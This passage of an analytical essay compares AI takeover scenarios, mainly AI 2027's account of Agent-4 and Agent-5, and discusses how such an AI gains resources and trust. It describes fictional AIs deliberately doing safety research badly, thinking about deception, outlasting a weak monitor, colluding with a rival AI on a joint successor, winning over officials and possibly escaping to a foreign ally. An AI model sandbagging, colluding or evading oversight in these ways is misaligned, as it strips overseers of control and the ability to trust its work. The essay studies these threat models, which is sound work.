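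| Land and permits | Needs none at first | The American and Chinese governments, which set up special economic zones |

Agent-5 relies on factory workers for physical work, as Yudkowsky's AI relies on one person with a beaker. The workers follow instructions it sends to their smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, and they know they are working for an AI. By the end of 2028, the factories are making a million robots a month. Agent-5 doesn't need to hide its income or invent an employer, because everyone involved believes it is doing what its owners want.

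Almost none of the objections to the earlier stories apply here. An AI that already runs the data centre never has to open an account, pass an identity check or stay within a cloud company's spending limits. Karnofsky describes a similar route, in which companies run enormous numbers of AIs for profit. Alexander, who objected that Sable shouldn't need to steal, had helped write *AI 2027* five months before Sable's story came out.

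### From acquisition to trust

Kokotajlo and colleagues still have to explain why people would keep giving power to an AI that wants to take it from them, particularly since Agent-4 gets caught. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety research with random noise added to its workings, as if it had been deliberately doing the research badly. Other tools suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Each result could have an innocent explanation. The safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

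A committee of company and government representatives then votes 6–4 to continue, mainly because DeepCent is only two months behind. Agent-4 makes about a year's worth of ordinary progress in AI methods each week, so OpenBrain would lose more than eight years' worth by pausing for two months. OpenBrain makes some quick changes, the warning signs disappear, and its leaders conclude that they have dealt with the risk.

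This step is argued, and readers can compare it with how companies and governments behave when evidence of danger is inconclusive and a competitor is close behind. It is also fragile, since two changed votes would have reversed the decision. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote a second ending, starting from the same vote, in which OpenBrain slows down and humans stay in control.

After the vote, Agent-5 has to win over the committee, the president, Congress and the armed forces. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because many of these people already want to beat China and to believe that Agent-5 is safe. They deliberately avoid claiming that a superintelligence could talk anyone into anything. Urban assumes much more when he compares persuading an adult to persuading a four-year-old.

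It is still a large assumption about institutions. Agent-5 has to keep nearly all officials satisfied for more than two years, while a lobbyist usually has to win over some officials as rivals lobby others. Governments would also have their own reasons to keep control. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander predicts that AIs good at hacking would put intense pressure on governments to step in, and that AI companies would end up in the same category as uranium miners, though probably not fully nationalised. In the scenario, government involvement gives the AI more resources and more overseers, and the takeover depends on those overseers failing.

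The other AIs fail as overseers for different reasons. Agent-3 reports what it finds but isn't capable enough to prove it. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and sides with its successor. DeepCent's AI understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same, and makes a deal with it. The two AIs design a joint successor to serve both their interests, and each side can check that the other is installing it. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can build such a thing today.

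In July 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a company's coding to a year and a half later. In November they added that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, with their medians somewhat later. Agent-4 still wouldn't have to steal or earn anything if it arrived later, but companies and governments would have longer to decide how much to entrust to an AI and to learn how to tell whether it deserves that trust.

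An AI that gets its resources because people trust it may also have to acquire its own if they stop trusting it. American intelligence agencies in the scenario worry that a rogue AI might escape and ally itself with a foreign government, which could supply money, hardware and helpers. If the committee had voted to shut it down, Agent-4 would have had to find such an ally or manage alone, and bank accounts and cloud companies would have mattered again.
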